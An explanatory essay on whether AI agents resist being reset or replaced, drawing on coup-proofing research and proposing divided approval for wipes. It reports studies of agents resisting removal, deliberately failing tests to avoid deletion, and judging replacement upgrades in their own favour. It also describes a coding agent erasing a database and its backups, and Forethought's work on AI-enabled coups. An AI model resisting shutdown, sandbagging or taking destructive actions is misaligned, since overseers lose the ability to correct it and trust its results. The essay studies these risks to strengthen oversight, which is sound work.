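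Some agents seemed to protect themselves. They deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence.

None of these experiments compares agents that expect routine resets with agents that expect to stay. Monthly resets give an agent more occasions to resist, but also leave it less to defend and less time to prepare. The evidence justifies taking away an agent's means of resisting before telling it that it will be removed, but doesn't show that frequent resets cause more resistance overall.

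### Assuring the agent of a place

Baturo and Olar argue that ministers plot less when they expect the ruler to find them another post. Giving an AI agent an equivalent assurance would raise *v*, the value of what follows removal. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar by replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode in which the agent kept its data and configuration. Resistance then blocked the required step in 12 per cent of runs, down from 24 per cent.

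The assurance reduced cases in which agents cited their own fate from 10 to 3 per cent of all runs, but cases in which they cited their task stayed at 12 per cent. With the assurance, the share of blocked steps fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A plain instruction may work better than reassurance. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had 23 models judge 1,000 software upgrades twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The performance figures were the same both times, so a consistent judge would give the same answer. Thirteen models favoured themselves in both roles in more than 40 per cent of the scenarios.

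With one Qwen model, describing the replacement as a refined version of the existing system cut this rate from 77 to 68 per cent. Instructing the model to accept replacement cut it to 32 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5 per cent, but in a test with real models' scores it often agreed to be replaced by weaker ones, so a low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. The purchasing agent should not decide whether the company replaces it, whatever model it uses.

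Anthropic gave its own models a limited assurance in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025). It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, though it did not promise to act on them.

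Anthropic gave four reasons for treating the retirement of models as a problem. The only one that concerns resistance is that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic sees training as part of the solution to this and hopes that gentler retirements will also help. The other reasons are that some users value particular models, that researchers lose the chance to study old ones and, most speculatively, that the models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

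Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full process, on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying customers can still use it. The model had asked for somewhere to share its reflections, so the company gave it a newsletter, and staff review each essay before posting it. Anthropic has not promised other models the same treatment. In *Model deprecations*, a guide for developers, the company repeats its commitment to preserve weights and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again.

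None of this shows that the commitments reduce resistance. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates of resistance in Zhang and colleagues' tests and Claude Opus 5.5 one of the lowest, although the same promise covers both. The models in these tests faced deletion regardless of Anthropic's real policy, so the results don't directly measure the promise's effect. An assurance also works only if the model believes it. In Anthropic's 2025 study, some models read that their replacement had the same priorities but objected that they couldn't verify this.

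A reset would leave the purchasing agent's weights intact, so preserving them would do little for it. It stands to lose its notes and its post. Instead of deleting the notes, the company could archive them under the control of someone outside purchasing. This would cost little and might remove a reason for the agent to resist, but anyone who restored the archive would also restore the agent's accumulated knowledge and any passwords the company had failed to change.

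### Who gains from agents that are easy to remove

If these measures work, whoever can move or wipe the agents becomes more powerful. Coup-proofing served the rulers who practised it, many of them dictators like Mobutu and Saddam Hussein, and weakening their officers did not make anyone else safer from those rulers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that AI could let a leader seize power over a country without persuading anyone to help. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. AI systems that surpassed human experts could replace these people, and a leader could have the systems built to obey one person. Forethought expects pressure to make such systems follow the law as well, but leaders have real authority and an interest in being obeyed, and a war or other crisis would weaken scrutiny.

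Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives South Korea in 2024 as an example of the check that would disappear. Several military commanders there refused orders during a constitutional crisis. The argument depends on institutions handing over their most sensitive work to AI, and on AI being far more capable than it was when Forethought first made the case in 2025. It holds even if AI systems are obedient, because a perfectly obedient system is more useful to someone planning a coup.

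Letting agents keep independent power, such as a hoard of passwords, is a poor check on their principals, since nobody can be sure what the agents would use it for. Refusal to carry out orders protected South Korea, and an AI agent can refuse an order without resisting its own removal. Forethought proposes training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and to alert independent bodies when someone asks for such help.

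An office that can reset every agent could wear such refusals down. Suppose the pump company's finance director asks the purchasing agent to pay an invoice from a firm that the director secretly owns, and the agent refuses. The director wipes it and tries again. If an instance refuses with probability *r* each time, independently of earlier attempts, the chance that one of *n* instances agrees is:

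1 − *rⁿ*

An agent that refuses nine times in ten has about a 90 per cent chance of giving in at least once in 22 attempts. A human clerk who refused would remember the request and could warn colleagues or the auditors, but a reset erases the agent's memory of the request, and the agent was the only witness.

Fragmentation can also hide wrongdoing, because each instance sees only a harmless-looking piece of the work. Forethought points out that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. Measures that stop an agent from accumulating power can therefore stop it from noticing that its principal is misusing it.

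### Dividing the power to reset

The power to reset agents can also be divided. Forethought recommends splitting the development of AI systems among separate teams, requiring several people to approve dangerous access, and keeping logs for others to review. For military AI, it proposes that orders pass through several officials or need approval from several, possibly with a judge who can veto them, so that no single person controls enough force for a coup. Its later proposals include making logs of government AI use official records.

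At the pump company, the finance director could request a wipe, but an auditor would have to approve it. Software outside the director's control would record the request, the reason and any recent refusals by the agent, and the auditor would keep the archived notes. The director could still replace an agent that hoards passwords, but would struggle to justify twenty-two wipes in a week.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these rules, though changing a government's contract with an AI company would require the company's agreement. It also concedes that some of its rules may slow governments' adoption of AI. Waiting for a second signature could be more serious in an emergency, because an agent may be doing damage in the meantime.

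How much speed the company loses depends on the rule it chooses. Suppose each official independently has an 80 per cent chance of being reachable within ten minutes and a 5 per cent chance of being willing to abuse the power.

| Who must approve a reset | Chance of approval within ten minutes | Chance that enough officials would abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 80 per cent | 5 per cent |
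| Both of two officials | 64 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| Any two of five | 99 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| Any three of five | 94 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

Requiring approval from both of two officials is slower than relying on one, but requiring it from any three of five is quicker and safer. The advantage shrinks if the officials aren't independent. A network failure could cut off all five at once, and a chief executive who appoints all five could choose people who never object, much as rulers give key ministries to relatives.

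The company can also require fewer approvals to pause an agent than to wipe it. Any one official could pause the purchasing agent and suspend its credentials, but it would take three to delete its notes, change its instructions or put it back to work. A mistaken pause might delay some castings, but it would leave the evidence intact. An official could still misuse the power to pause, for instance to stop an agent from reporting a suspicious invoice. Every pause should therefore alert the auditor and expire after a few hours unless other officials agree to extend it.

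Some emergencies happen too fast for either arrangement to help. The coding agent erased PocketOS's database and backups in about nine seconds, so even a single official with full authority would have been too late. Only limits already built into the agent's permissions could have stopped it.
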